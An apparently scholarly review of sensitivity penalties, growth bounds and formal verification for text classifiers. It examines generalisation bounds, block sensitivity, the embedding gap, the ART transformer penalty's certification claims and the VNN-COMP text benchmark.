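The BiLSTM results are harder to predict, because any advantage growth bounds have over IBP on a single cell may disappear over a whole sentence. If the composed bound certified almost no reviews but linear relaxation certified many on the same network, the problem would be the composition. If both certified almost none but exact enumeration showed that the network was robust to single substitutions, a better verifier would help more than a new training penalty.

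## What low sensitivity says about generalisation

Bouri and Saoud claim that a small growth bound matrix also improves generalisation, meaning performance on texts outside the training set. They argue that the penalty on $M$ makes the decision boundary smoother. "Generalisation" can mean high accuracy on unmodified test data, a small gap between training and test accuracy, or a proved limit on that gap, and each needs its own evidence.

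### Accuracy and the gap

Bouri and Saoud's evidence is clean test accuracy. Compared with standard training, the GBM penalty raises accuracy by 0.5 points for both networks on IMDB (from 89.7% to 90.2% for the CNN) and by 0.2 points for the CNN on Yahoo, but lowers it by 1.7 points for the BiLSTM on Yahoo. S4 also loses accuracy, while the classifier on BERT's vectors matches ordinary BERT at 92.1%.

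These gains are small. With 25,000 test reviews, the difference in accuracy between two networks has a standard error of up to about 0.27 points, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varies between training runs. Freezing the word vectors may also have helped, since the standard-training scores come from networks whose word vectors were adjusted during training. In all four cases, clean accuracy is lower with the curvature penalty of Bouri and colleagues than with standard training, by 0.7 to 10.3 points.

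A network can have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still classify poorly. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has almost no gap. Jia and colleagues' certified CNN scored 86% on its training reviews and 81% on new ones, a gap of 5 points. A normally trained network that scored 100% and 89% would have a gap of 11 points but classify new reviews more accurately. Neither growth bound paper reports training accuracy, so we don't know whether the penalties narrow the gap.

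### What a proved limit has to contain

A certificate of generalisation needs a confidence level, a sample size, a measure of the model and a limit on the error rate that is below 1. The confidence level is necessary because a randomly drawn training set can be unrepresentative, and the sample size determines how likely that is. The measure of the model accounts for the network having been trained to fit these particular texts, which makes its training error too low an estimate of its error on new texts. A limit of 1 or more is true of every classifier, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With two equally common classes, a useful limit has to be below 0.5, the error rate of guessing.

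The growth bound guarantee involves no random sample, so it cannot limit the error on new texts by itself.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler certificate that doesn't involve sensitivity, provided nobody used the test set to choose the network. With 25,000 test reviews and 99% confidence, the true accuracy is at most 0.96 points lower than the measured one. The CNN scored 90.2%, so at this confidence its accuracy on new reviews of the same kind is at least 89.2%. A bound based on training data should be judged against this one, although it might also explain why the network generalises.

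### From robustness to generalisation

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, derive a limit on the gap from a form of robustness. They divide all possible labelled inputs into $K$ cells before seeing the training data. A learning algorithm is $(K, \epsilon)$-robust if the trained model's loss at any point differs by at most $\epsilon$ from its loss at any training example in the same cell. If no loss exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

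$$|\text{expected loss} - \text{training loss}| \le \epsilon + B\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The two terms correspond to two sources of error. Within a cell, the loss on a new example can differ from the loss on a training example by at most $\epsilon$. The share of training examples in each cell may also differ from the cell's true probability. A standard inequality for random counts limits the sum of these differences over all cells to the square root in the bound.

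Robustness certificates can show that $\epsilon = 0$ in this argument. Suppose that the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, that each cell contains only one label, and that the certificate for each training text covers the whole cell containing that text. The loss is then constant on every cell with a training text. If only 80% of the training texts have such certificates, Xu and Mannor's weaker pseudo-robustness still applies, and the limit rises by 0.2.

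### How the number of cells grows

The square root is small only if there are far fewer cells than training examples. With IMDB's 25,000 training reviews, 99% confidence and $B = 1$, it exceeds 1 when there are more than 18,027 cells. The following calculation scales each input coordinate to the range 0 to 1, divides that range into ten equal parts, and uses separate cells for the two labels.

| Input coordinates | Cells | Square-root term |
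|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 3.33 |

The limit is useless for four or more coordinates, and a single GloVe vector has 300. Yahoo's 1.4 million training questions, with ten labels, would barely allow five coordinates, with a term of 0.995. Cutting each coordinate in half instead of into ten parts still gives about $4 \times 10^{90}$ cells for a single IMDB word.

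Text consists of separate words, so we could also divide the vocabulary into groups of similar words and put two texts in the same cell if their words match group by group. With 5,000 groups and texts of 20 words, there are about $1.9 \times 10^{74}$ cells. The argument applies to a new text only if a training text lies in the same cell, that is, if the new text is a word-for-word paraphrase of a training text. New film reviews are almost never such paraphrases, so we can infer little about them from robustness to synonyms.

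### Counting only the occupied cells

Most of these cells contain no training example. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replace most of the dependence on $K$ with the number $T$ of cells that contain at least one. In their bound, the square-root term becomes

$$B\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

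where $B$ only has to cap the loss of the trained model, instead of every model that training could have produced. The total number of cells now matters only through its logarithm.

This is a large improvement when $K$ is extremely large, but the result can still exceed 1. For the 20-word texts above, with 25,000 training examples and 99% confidence, the term stays below 1 only if the training texts fall into at most 15 cells. If each text has its own cell, the term is about 385.

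Kawaguchi and colleagues find that $T$ is far smaller than $K$, which they describe as an exponential improvement. The real datasets in their experiments consist of images. For MNIST, with 784 pixels per image and cells of width 0.1, a bound below 1 would still require the 60,000 training digits to occupy no more than three cells.

They also project the images onto three random directions, which reduces $K$ to 100 and leaves fewer than 30 cells occupied. They call their bound significantly tighter here too, but their formula gives 0.18 for 29 occupied cells at 99% confidence, while Xu and Mannor's gives 0.05 for all 100. Their formula is tighter in this case only if at most two cells are occupied. The projection can also put very different images into the same cell, which tends to make $\epsilon$ large.

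### Where a growth bound could enter

A growth bound can supply $\epsilon$. Errors jump from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so we need a loss that changes gradually. One choice is 1 when the correct class's margin is 0 or less, 0 when it is $\theta$ or more, and a straight line in between. This loss is never smaller than the error. Let $G_j$ bound the derivative of the margin in coordinate $j$, including the final layer. If a cell has width $w_j$ in that coordinate, the loss varies within the cell by at most

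$$\epsilon = \frac1\theta\sum_j G_j w_j .$$

Separate bounds for each coordinate have an advantage here over a Lipschitz constant alone, because they show which coordinates are insensitive enough to leave uncut. Suppose that each text is one word with 300 coordinates between 0 and 1, that $\theta = 1$, and that the margin's slope is at most 1 in three coordinates and at most 0.0001 in the others. Cutting only the three sensitive coordinates into ten parts gives 2,000 cells and $\epsilon = 0.33$.

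The cells must not depend on the training data, but we only learn which coordinates are sensitive after training. We can therefore require the limit to hold for every choice of three coordinates at once. There are 4,455,100 choices, but their number enters through a logarithm, so the square-root term only rises from 0.334 to 0.335. The total is 0.67 before adding the training loss. This is below 1 but still worse than the expected error of 0.5 from guessing between two classes.

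This is much harder for a film review. At the maximum length of 512 words, a review has 153,600 coordinates, and an important word can appear at almost any position. Few coordinates can therefore remain uncut. For an LSTM, $G$ would also need the word-by-word composition described earlier.

Xu and Mannor use the weights of a feedforward network in a similar way. If the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most $\alpha$ and the activation's slope is at most $\beta$, then a network of $d$ layers has $\epsilon = \alpha^d\beta^d\gamma$ for cells of width $\gamma$. This value doesn't depend on the number of neurons per layer. A growth bound matrix composed layer by layer has row sums no larger than $\alpha^d\beta^d$, so its largest row sum can replace $\alpha^d\beta^d$ and may give a smaller $\epsilon$. For an LSTM, the corresponding product can grow exponentially with the length of the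 text, as the product in a certificate can.

A bound on the norm of the derivatives can also reduce $K$. Kawaguchi and colleagues quote a result for networks whose decision boundary is at least $\gamma$ away from the training examples, with

$$K = 2\left(\frac{2C}{\gamma}\right)^k,$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the region that the data occupy and $C$ describes its size and shape. For a given margin, halving the Lipschitz constant doubles the certified radius, so $K$ shrinks by a factor of $2^k$. Even with $k = 10$, however, 25,000 examples give a square-root term below 1 only if $\gamma$ is at least $0.8C$, so the distance to the boundary must be comparable to the size of the data region.

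These calculations don't rule out a useful generalisation bound for text classifiers. Other bounds depend on the complexity of the functions a network can represent, measured for example by the norms of its weights or derivatives, rather than on the number of cells.

### Robustness is not necessary for generalisation

Xu and Mannor also prove that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Weak robustness only requires the average loss on almost any large test sample to be no worse, in the limit, than the average training loss. The definition doesn't mention small changes to an input, so it allows a steep decision boundary. A classifier that is right on every input has no gap between training and test error, however sharply its scores change. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) also states that a model that generalises well need not come from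 a robust learning algorithm.

### Block sensitivity

Most experiments on sensitivity and learning use a different measure from $M$. For a function of $n$ bits, the sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped individually. It is highest for parity, which indicates whether the number of ones is even, because every flip changes the output.

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapt this idea to language. They let the classifier's output $f$ run from −1 to 1, divide the text into separate sets of words $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and measure how much the output varies when plausible language replaces one set at a time. The block sensitivity is the largest total over all such divisions:

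$$\mathrm{bs}(f,x) = \max_{P_1,\dots,P_m}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \,\big|\, X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P_i\big).$$

In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a language model generated only positive replacements for "gorgeous", so that word contributes nothing to the sensitivity. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", it generated both "honest" and "bleak" for "funny", and the variance was 0.58. The sets of replaced words can contain several words because replacing a whole phrase may change the class even when replacing any one of its words would not.

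Unlike a growth bound, block sensitivity allows replacements that change the meaning, and it averages over them instead of taking the worst case. Unlike $M$, the block sensitivity of the predictions also doesn't depend on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes their derivatives ten times larger but doesn't change any predicted class.

Hahn and colleagues found that, on 7-bit inputs, LSTMs with random weights consistently had lower block sensitivity than randomly chosen functions, which have a value of around 4.5. The researchers then trained LSTMs with 128 hidden units on functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits. The networks learned low-sensitivity functions perfectly and quickly, but after 100,000 training steps they did little better than chance on the most sensitive ones. Because the training and test examples came from the same complete set of inputs, this experiment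 shows what LSTMs can readily fit, not how well they generalise to unseen inputs.

### Sensitivity during training

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares the sensitivity of LSTMs and transformers, measured as the probability that flipping a random input bit changes the output. Under the usual random initialisation, both architectures had low sensitivity, and transformers had lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

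They then trained transformers and LSTMs on sets of 1,000 randomly labelled 40-bit strings until the networks made no training errors. Sensitivity rose during training, and the transformers ended with much lower values than the LSTMs. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so every network's expected accuracy on new strings is 50%. Both architectures therefore have an expected gap of 50 points between training and test accuracy despite their different sensitivities, so lower sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

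The result was different on a set of tasks with a simple rule, where the label depended on only a few bits of the input. When 10% of the training labels were deliberately wrong, transformers generalised almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the noise and did poorly on new strings. This fits the idea that a preference for low-sensitivity functions helps when the true rule has low sensitivity. But the two architectures differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sensitivity.

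Sensitivity also rose during training for both kinds of network on IMDB and SST. This makes it harder to interpret any correlation between sensitivity and the generalisation gap, which Bhattamishra and colleagues explore for sentiment classifiers. A network early in training has low sensitivity and has not yet fitted its training data closely, so its gap will usually be small too. Showing that low sensitivity causes the smaller gap would require comparing networks with the same training accuracy, some trained with a sensitivity penalty and some without.

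### When a task needs sensitivity

Some language tasks require a classifier to respond strongly to small changes in the input. Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks and found it was higher for the challenging tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, than for simple text classification. Simple word-based classifiers and BiLSTMs without pretrained contextual vectors performed worse on tasks with higher sensitivity. Within a task, sensitivity also predicted which inputs were hard for these models.

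A limit on sensitivity can make such tasks impossible to learn. Hahn and colleagues prove that if a network averages features over windows of $k$ words, then

$$\mathrm{bs}(f,x) \le 2L^2C^2k^2,$$

where $C$ is the largest length of a window's feature vector and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything after the averaging. With $k = 3$ and $L = C = 1$, the limit is 18 for texts of any length. Lowering $L$ to 0.2 reduces it to 0.72, barely more than the contribution of "funny" in the example above. The proof covers convolutional networks with average pooling but not the max-pooling of the growth bound papers. On a string of $n$ zeros, a max-pooled filter that detects a single 1 already has a sensitivity of $n$.

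A classifier must ignore synonym substitutions but respond when a word is replaced by its opposite. If "good" and "bad" are less than 1.0 apart in the embedding, no classifier can label "a good film" and "a bad film" correctly and have a certificate for every point within 0.5 of each, because the two regions overlap. A certificate restricted to the listed synonyms may avoid this conflict, but the penalty on $M$ adds up all the entries, whether synonyms or only opposites differ in the corresponding coordinates. Weighting each entry by how far synonyms move its coordinate would leave the network freer to tell opposites apart.

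Pretrained vectors may reduce the conflict. Hahn and colleagues suggest that models such as BERT succeed partly because a low-sensitivity classifier can predict the answer from their vectors. This would fit the unchanged clean accuracy in Bouri and Saoud's BERT experiment, where the penalty allows BERT itself to be as sensitive as the task requires.

The S-GBT penalty may have reduced clean accuracy by removing distinctions that the task needs, though for the CNN the change from ReLU to tanh could also have contributed. Training accuracy would help show whether the networks underfit. Comparing errors across test texts would be a more specific test, because if the penalty removes needed distinctions, the additional errors should be concentrated on texts with high block sensitivity.

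## What a valid certificate leaves unproved about a language system

When a verifier certifies a review by carrying sound bounds through every cell of an LSTM, no listed substitution can change the review's label. Anyone deploying the classifier still has to check whether the label is right, whether the list contains the rewordings people actually use, and whether the proof covers the rest of the system.

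### Stable labels can be wrong

A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Predictions on a test set can also be checked against known labels to see whether they are correct, but live text has no known labels.

An attacker may also have altered the text before the classifier receives it. The certificate then covers allowed substitutions in the altered text, so it shows that the original would have received the same label only if those substitutions can restore the original. Nearest-neighbour lists don't guarantee this because they aren't always symmetric. "Film" might be among the 8 words nearest to "biopic" even though "biopic" isn't among the 8 nearest to "film". If the attacker replaced "biopic" with "film", the certificate for the received text wouldn't cover the original. Making the lists symmetric would fix this.

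Many verifiers are also based on exact real arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds every result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how this annual contest between verification tools handles the difference. The organisers rerun each claimed counterexample in a fixed software environment. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. Rounding could also change the class when a certificate's cap almost equals the margin.

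Verifiers can have bugs. The 2026 competition organisers counted 94 results from fourth-placed NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. In the long term, they want to require verifiers to supply proofs that other software can check.

### Close in the embedding, different in meaning

Word embeddings such as GloVe are learned from the contexts in which words appear. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors can be close together even though swapping them reverses a review's meaning. On the other hand, "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" ask for the same information but share almost no words.

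Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. In one of their examples, a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?". A language model rephrased this as a question about whether someone takes pleasure in having a conversation, which is no longer about the chatbot's identity. If both sentences fall in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the network gives them the same label, so one of the labels must be wrong.

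Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, list four differences from image verification:

- A small change to an image gives another image, but an arbitrary change to a sentence may not give a sentence.
- Changes to an image can be invisible, whereas readers see a changed word and have to judge whether the meaning survived.
- Pixels always take values from the same range, but vocabularies differ between collections of text.
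- Verifiers usually succeed only on small regions, and a small region around a sentence may contain no other sentence.

They tested the last point on R-U-A-Robot, a collection of questions that a chatbot might have to answer by disclosing that it is a machine. They used Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into one vector, to represent each question with 384 coordinates. They drew boxes around the 1,904 positive training questions, which clearly ask about the chatbot's nature. The table shows how many new questions fell inside the boxes.

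| Region | Positive test questions inside | Negative test questions inside |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 74.26% | 7.25% |
| One box, rotated to fit the data | 54.90% | 0.78% |
| 29 smaller boxes | 15.20% | 0% |
| 4 smaller boxes, rotated | 36.52% | 0% |

Proving that the network labels everything in the first box "positive" would also prove that it misclassifies 7.25% of the negative test questions. The 29 smaller boxes avoid this error, but they miss about 85% of the new positive questions.

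None of these boxes passed verification in 384 dimensions, even though a linear classifier could almost separate the classes. The verifier, ERAN, verified only cubes that extended at most 0.001 from a question in each coordinate, while the two closest questions in the data were 0.05 apart. The paper doesn't specify the distance metric. Even if it is Euclidean, any two questions must differ by at least $0.05/\sqrt{384}$, or about 0.0026, in some coordinate, so no such cube contains a second question from the data.

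After reducing the vectors to 30 coordinates, the researchers tried to verify networks on two boxes, one containing six training questions and the other three. The questions in each box were nearly identical, such as "who am i chatting with?" with and without a typing error. Only networks with robust training passed. The paper leaves open whether the networks that failed had real errors in the boxes or ERAN's bounds were too loose.

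### Measuring the gap

In their later *NLP Verification* paper, Casadio and colleagues propose reporting three quantities together. Verifiability is the share of regions that a verifier can prove. Generalisability measures how well those regions capture new sentences with the same meaning, which they test by generating further rewordings. Embedding error measures the extent to which sentences of the wrong class fall inside the regions.

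The first two tend to conflict. Shrinking a ball around a sentence makes the proof easier but leaves fewer sentences inside. To ease the conflict, Casadio and colleagues build each region from rewordings of a sentence:

1. Generate variants with typing errors, dropped, repeated or reordered words, and rephrasings from a language model.
2. Turn the original and its variants into vectors with a sentence embedding.
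3. Enclose the vectors in a box, rotated if necessary to fit them better.
4. Train the classifier on the worst points that a gradient search finds inside the boxes.
5. Run a verifier on each box.

These boxes were both easier to verify and better at capturing new sentences than balls or cubes drawn without regard to meaning. Comparing volumes showed that the improvement came partly from the boxes' size and partly from their shape. Networks trained on the boxes were also easier to verify than those trained with ordinary data augmentation or adversarial training on balls. Marabou, which searches for an exact answer instead of relying on bounds alone, verified more regions than the bound-based tools.

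The first step, automatic rewording, limits the value of all the others because it can change a sentence's meaning. Whether negating a verb or changing its tense matters can depend on the question. For medical queries, Casadio and colleagues left out negation because "no pain when straightening knee" is a different complaint from "pain when straightening knee". They also checked the generated sentences using human ratings and similarity measures. Any mistakes these checks miss carry over into the certificate.

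### The certified words and the attackers' words

In the growth bound papers, a valid certificate would cover only substitutions from the stated synonym set, which contains up to 8 GloVe neighbours within a distance of 0.5. The papers' attacks take synonyms from other sources, so the certificate would not rule out a successful attack.

*ART*, the same research group's paper on transformers (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), also has this mismatch. It defines the set by nearest neighbours in embedding space, but its TextFooler attack considers up to 50 candidates per word from an embedding that keeps antonyms apart. Its BERT-Attack takes up to 50 from a language model that fills in a hidden word, and TextBugger uses up to 8 GloVe neighbours and also introduces typing errors.

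Suppose a certificate covers 8 replacements per word and an attacker has 50, including those 8. The certificate covers 16% of the ways to replace one word, but only 0.4% of the ways to replace three particular words, because each replacement must be among the 8 covered for that word.

A distance limit can also mean that a certificate covers very little. If a word's nearest neighbour is more than 0.5 away, the word has no replacements, and the word-substitution set of a text made up of such words contains only the original text. Reporting the average number of replacements per word would show how much a certificate covers.

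The stated set also excludes insertions and deletions, so it doesn't include "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?", where the user has left out "me". The Levenshtein, ARC and smoothing methods described earlier address such edits, with the limits noted there.

### The attention sensitivity tensor

Modern language systems mostly use transformers, which process all the words together through a mechanism called self-attention. Each row of a matrix $X$ holds the vector for one token, a word or part of a word. A self-attention layer computes

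$$Z(X) = C(X)\,XW_V, \qquad C(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ contain learned weights, and $d_k$ is the number of columns in $W_K$. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token's new vector is therefore a weighted average of the vectors in $XW_V$.

The attention sensitivity tensor (AST) bounds the first derivatives of this layer over a domain of inputs:

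$$\left|\frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}}(X)\right| \le A_{ifjg}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ number the tokens, and $f$ and $g$ number the coordinates of their output and input vectors. The tensor is a growth bound matrix with its entries arranged by token, and it does not bound curvature as the S-GBT does. With $V = XW_V$, each derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}} = C_{ij}(W_V)_{gf} + \sum_m \frac{\partial C_{im}}{\partial X_{jg}}V_{mf}.$$

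The first part is the direct effect of changing token $j$, and the second comes from the change in the attention weights. Interval arithmetic bounds both.

The paper's bound on the attention weights is sound but loose. For two tokens whose scores both range from −1 to 1, it limits each weight to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1 and the true maximum is 0.88. The bound is loose because it uses a token's highest score in the numerator and its lowest in the denominator. Using the token's highest score in both places gives the exact maximum.

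Bouri and colleagues added the sum of the entries for every attention layer to the training loss. They tested this penalty, called ART, on BERT with IMDB reviews and with QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The figures are percent accuracy, and the attack results use 1,000 test samples per dataset.

| Dataset and test | Standard BERT | Best earlier defence | ART |
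|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, clean | 92.1 | 93.5 | 91.9 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 10.3 | 84.4 | 85.3 |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 5.8 | 60.8 | 72.9 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 5.3 | 67.2 | 78.3 |
| QNLI, clean | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| QNLI, TextFooler | 5.8 | 27.6 | 64.5 |
| QNLI, BERT-Attack | 3.5 | 21.4 | 43.4 |
| QNLI, TextBugger | 10.9 | 37.1 | 42.3 |

The gains over standard BERT are very large. The lead over the best earlier defence is small for TextFooler on IMDB, and the table omits the 90.6% that Bouri and Saoud reported for GBM with frozen BERT on 500 reviews. ART also improved image classifiers. A small vision transformer kept 48.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a two-step gradient attack, compared with 29.53% for the best earlier method.

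The code may not compute the tensor in the definition. For a 256-token review, that tensor would have about 460 billion entries across BERT's 12 layers, or 1.9 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. Yet ART adds only 0.04 minutes (2.4 seconds) to an epoch of 25,000 reviews. The training must use a much smaller calculation, and an appendix refers to a "gradient-based structure" that approximates the sensitivity.

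The penalty also has the scaling problem described earlier for the growth bound matrix, since larger weights in the next linear layer can offset a smaller $W_V$. In one layer of a vision transformer, the reported sum fell from 833.38 to 0.0408. Without knowing the size of the next layer's weights, we can't tell how much of this drop is a real loss of sensitivity.

### Does ART provide certificates?

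The main results are all accuracies under attack. An appendix reports "certified accuracy" within a Euclidean distance of the input, with 93.8% on IMDB and 89.4% on QNLI at a radius of 1.0. These numbers come from dividing the margin by an estimate of the predicted score's sensitivity:

$$\epsilon = \frac{m(X)}{\|\nabla_Z h_c(X)^\top A\|_q},$$

where $h_c$ is the predicted class's score and $q$ depends on the norm for the input change. This formula doesn't give a sound radius, for several reasons:

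- **It leaves out the rival score.** Take two classes with scores $z$ and $-z$, where $z$ has sensitivity 1 to the input. At $z = 0.5$ the margin is 1, so the formula gives a radius of 1, but the class can change at a distance of 0.5.
- **It lets signs cancel.** If $h_c = Z_1 - Z_2$, with $Z_1 = x$ and $Z_2 = -x$, both entries of $A$ can equal 1. The formula subtracts one from the other and gets a sensitivity of 0, but $h_c = 2x$.
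- **It uses the slope at one point.** The proof needs a bound on the gradient $\nabla_Z h_c$ throughout the region, while the formula takes its value at the original input.
- **It leaves out a route through the network.** BERT adds each attention layer's input to its output, so the scores also depend on the input directly.

The experiments then replace the sensitivity term with the gradient-based approximation, which isn't an upper bound either. The reported values are estimates of stability, so the paper doesn't establish a certified accuracy for any network.

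Even if the proofs were valid, the reported values would only be the share of predictions that are stable, whether right or wrong. At a radius of 0.1, the paper reports 98.8% on QNLI, where clean accuracy is 90.7%. If both figures covered the same inputs, at least 8.1% of those inputs would have a stable but wrong prediction.

A figure in the appendix shows synonyms of "fantastic" inside circles that supposedly mark certified distances. The plot projects the word vectors onto two dimensions, which can bring points closer together but never move them apart. A word inside a circle may therefore lie outside the certified region in the full embedding.

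The incorrect Lipschitz claim from the growth bound paper's appendix reappears here. For 256 tokens with 768 numbers each, the claimed constant can be too small by a factor of up to 196,608.

### How large a transformer can verifiers handle?

A sound certificate for BERT would have to cover its feedforward layers, normalisation and residual connections as well as attention. Casadio and colleagues' survey of text verification lists deterministic methods for transformers with around a million parameters. Randomised smoothing, which gives only statistical guarantees, has been applied to models with hundreds of millions to around a billion parameters.

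The networks in VNN-COMP's 2026 transformer benchmark are smaller still. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers with two and three layers, three attention heads and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. BERT has more than a thousand times as many parameters. The team that proposed the networks kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. Each pixel may change by at most 1/255, and a verifier has 100 seconds per image.

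The limit on verification depends on more than parameter count. Another benchmark, which includes image generators, some built with vision transformers, has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers can vary. In a 256-token text with 768 numbers per token, an attacker who can replace every word may change 196,608 input numbers. Verifying larger networks may become feasible sooner for properties with few changing inputs than for arbitrary rewording.

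### Text in the verification competition

VNN-COMP includes a text benchmark, safeNLP, which comes from Casadio and colleagues' work. It starts from the vectors that Sentence-BERT produces, so the transformer itself is not verified. The benchmark has two classifiers, each with 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs, or about 4,200 parameters. One recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical queries.

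Each task is to determine within 20 seconds whether a classifier labels every point in a box "positive". The box encloses the vectors of one sentence's variants. The 2026 competition had 1,080 such tasks, nearly a third of the 3,373 in its regular track. Together they counted as only one of the 24 equally weighted benchmarks in the final score.

| Tool | Regular-track score, all benchmarks |
|---|---|
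| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 |

These totals also include images, control systems and other applications, but they allow us to calculate a lower bound for text. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 tasks in the regular track and left 209 unsolved. Even if all 209 were among the 1,080 safeNLP tasks, it solved the other 871, or about 81%.

A task counts as solved when a verifier either proves robustness or finds a point with the wrong label, so not every solved task yields a certificate. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists both proofs and counterexamples for safeNLP, with run times from about 1 to 26 seconds.

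The proofs cover only what happens after Sentence-BERT has turned a sentence into a vector. They don't limit where the vector of a new sentence can land, so the vector of a question with an unfamiliar typing error may fall outside every verified box. The benchmark's proposal includes using such classifiers as filters for larger systems. A verified filter might correctly classify a user's message as asking whether they are talking to a machine, but the certificate doesn't cover whether the chatbot behind the filter answers truthfully.
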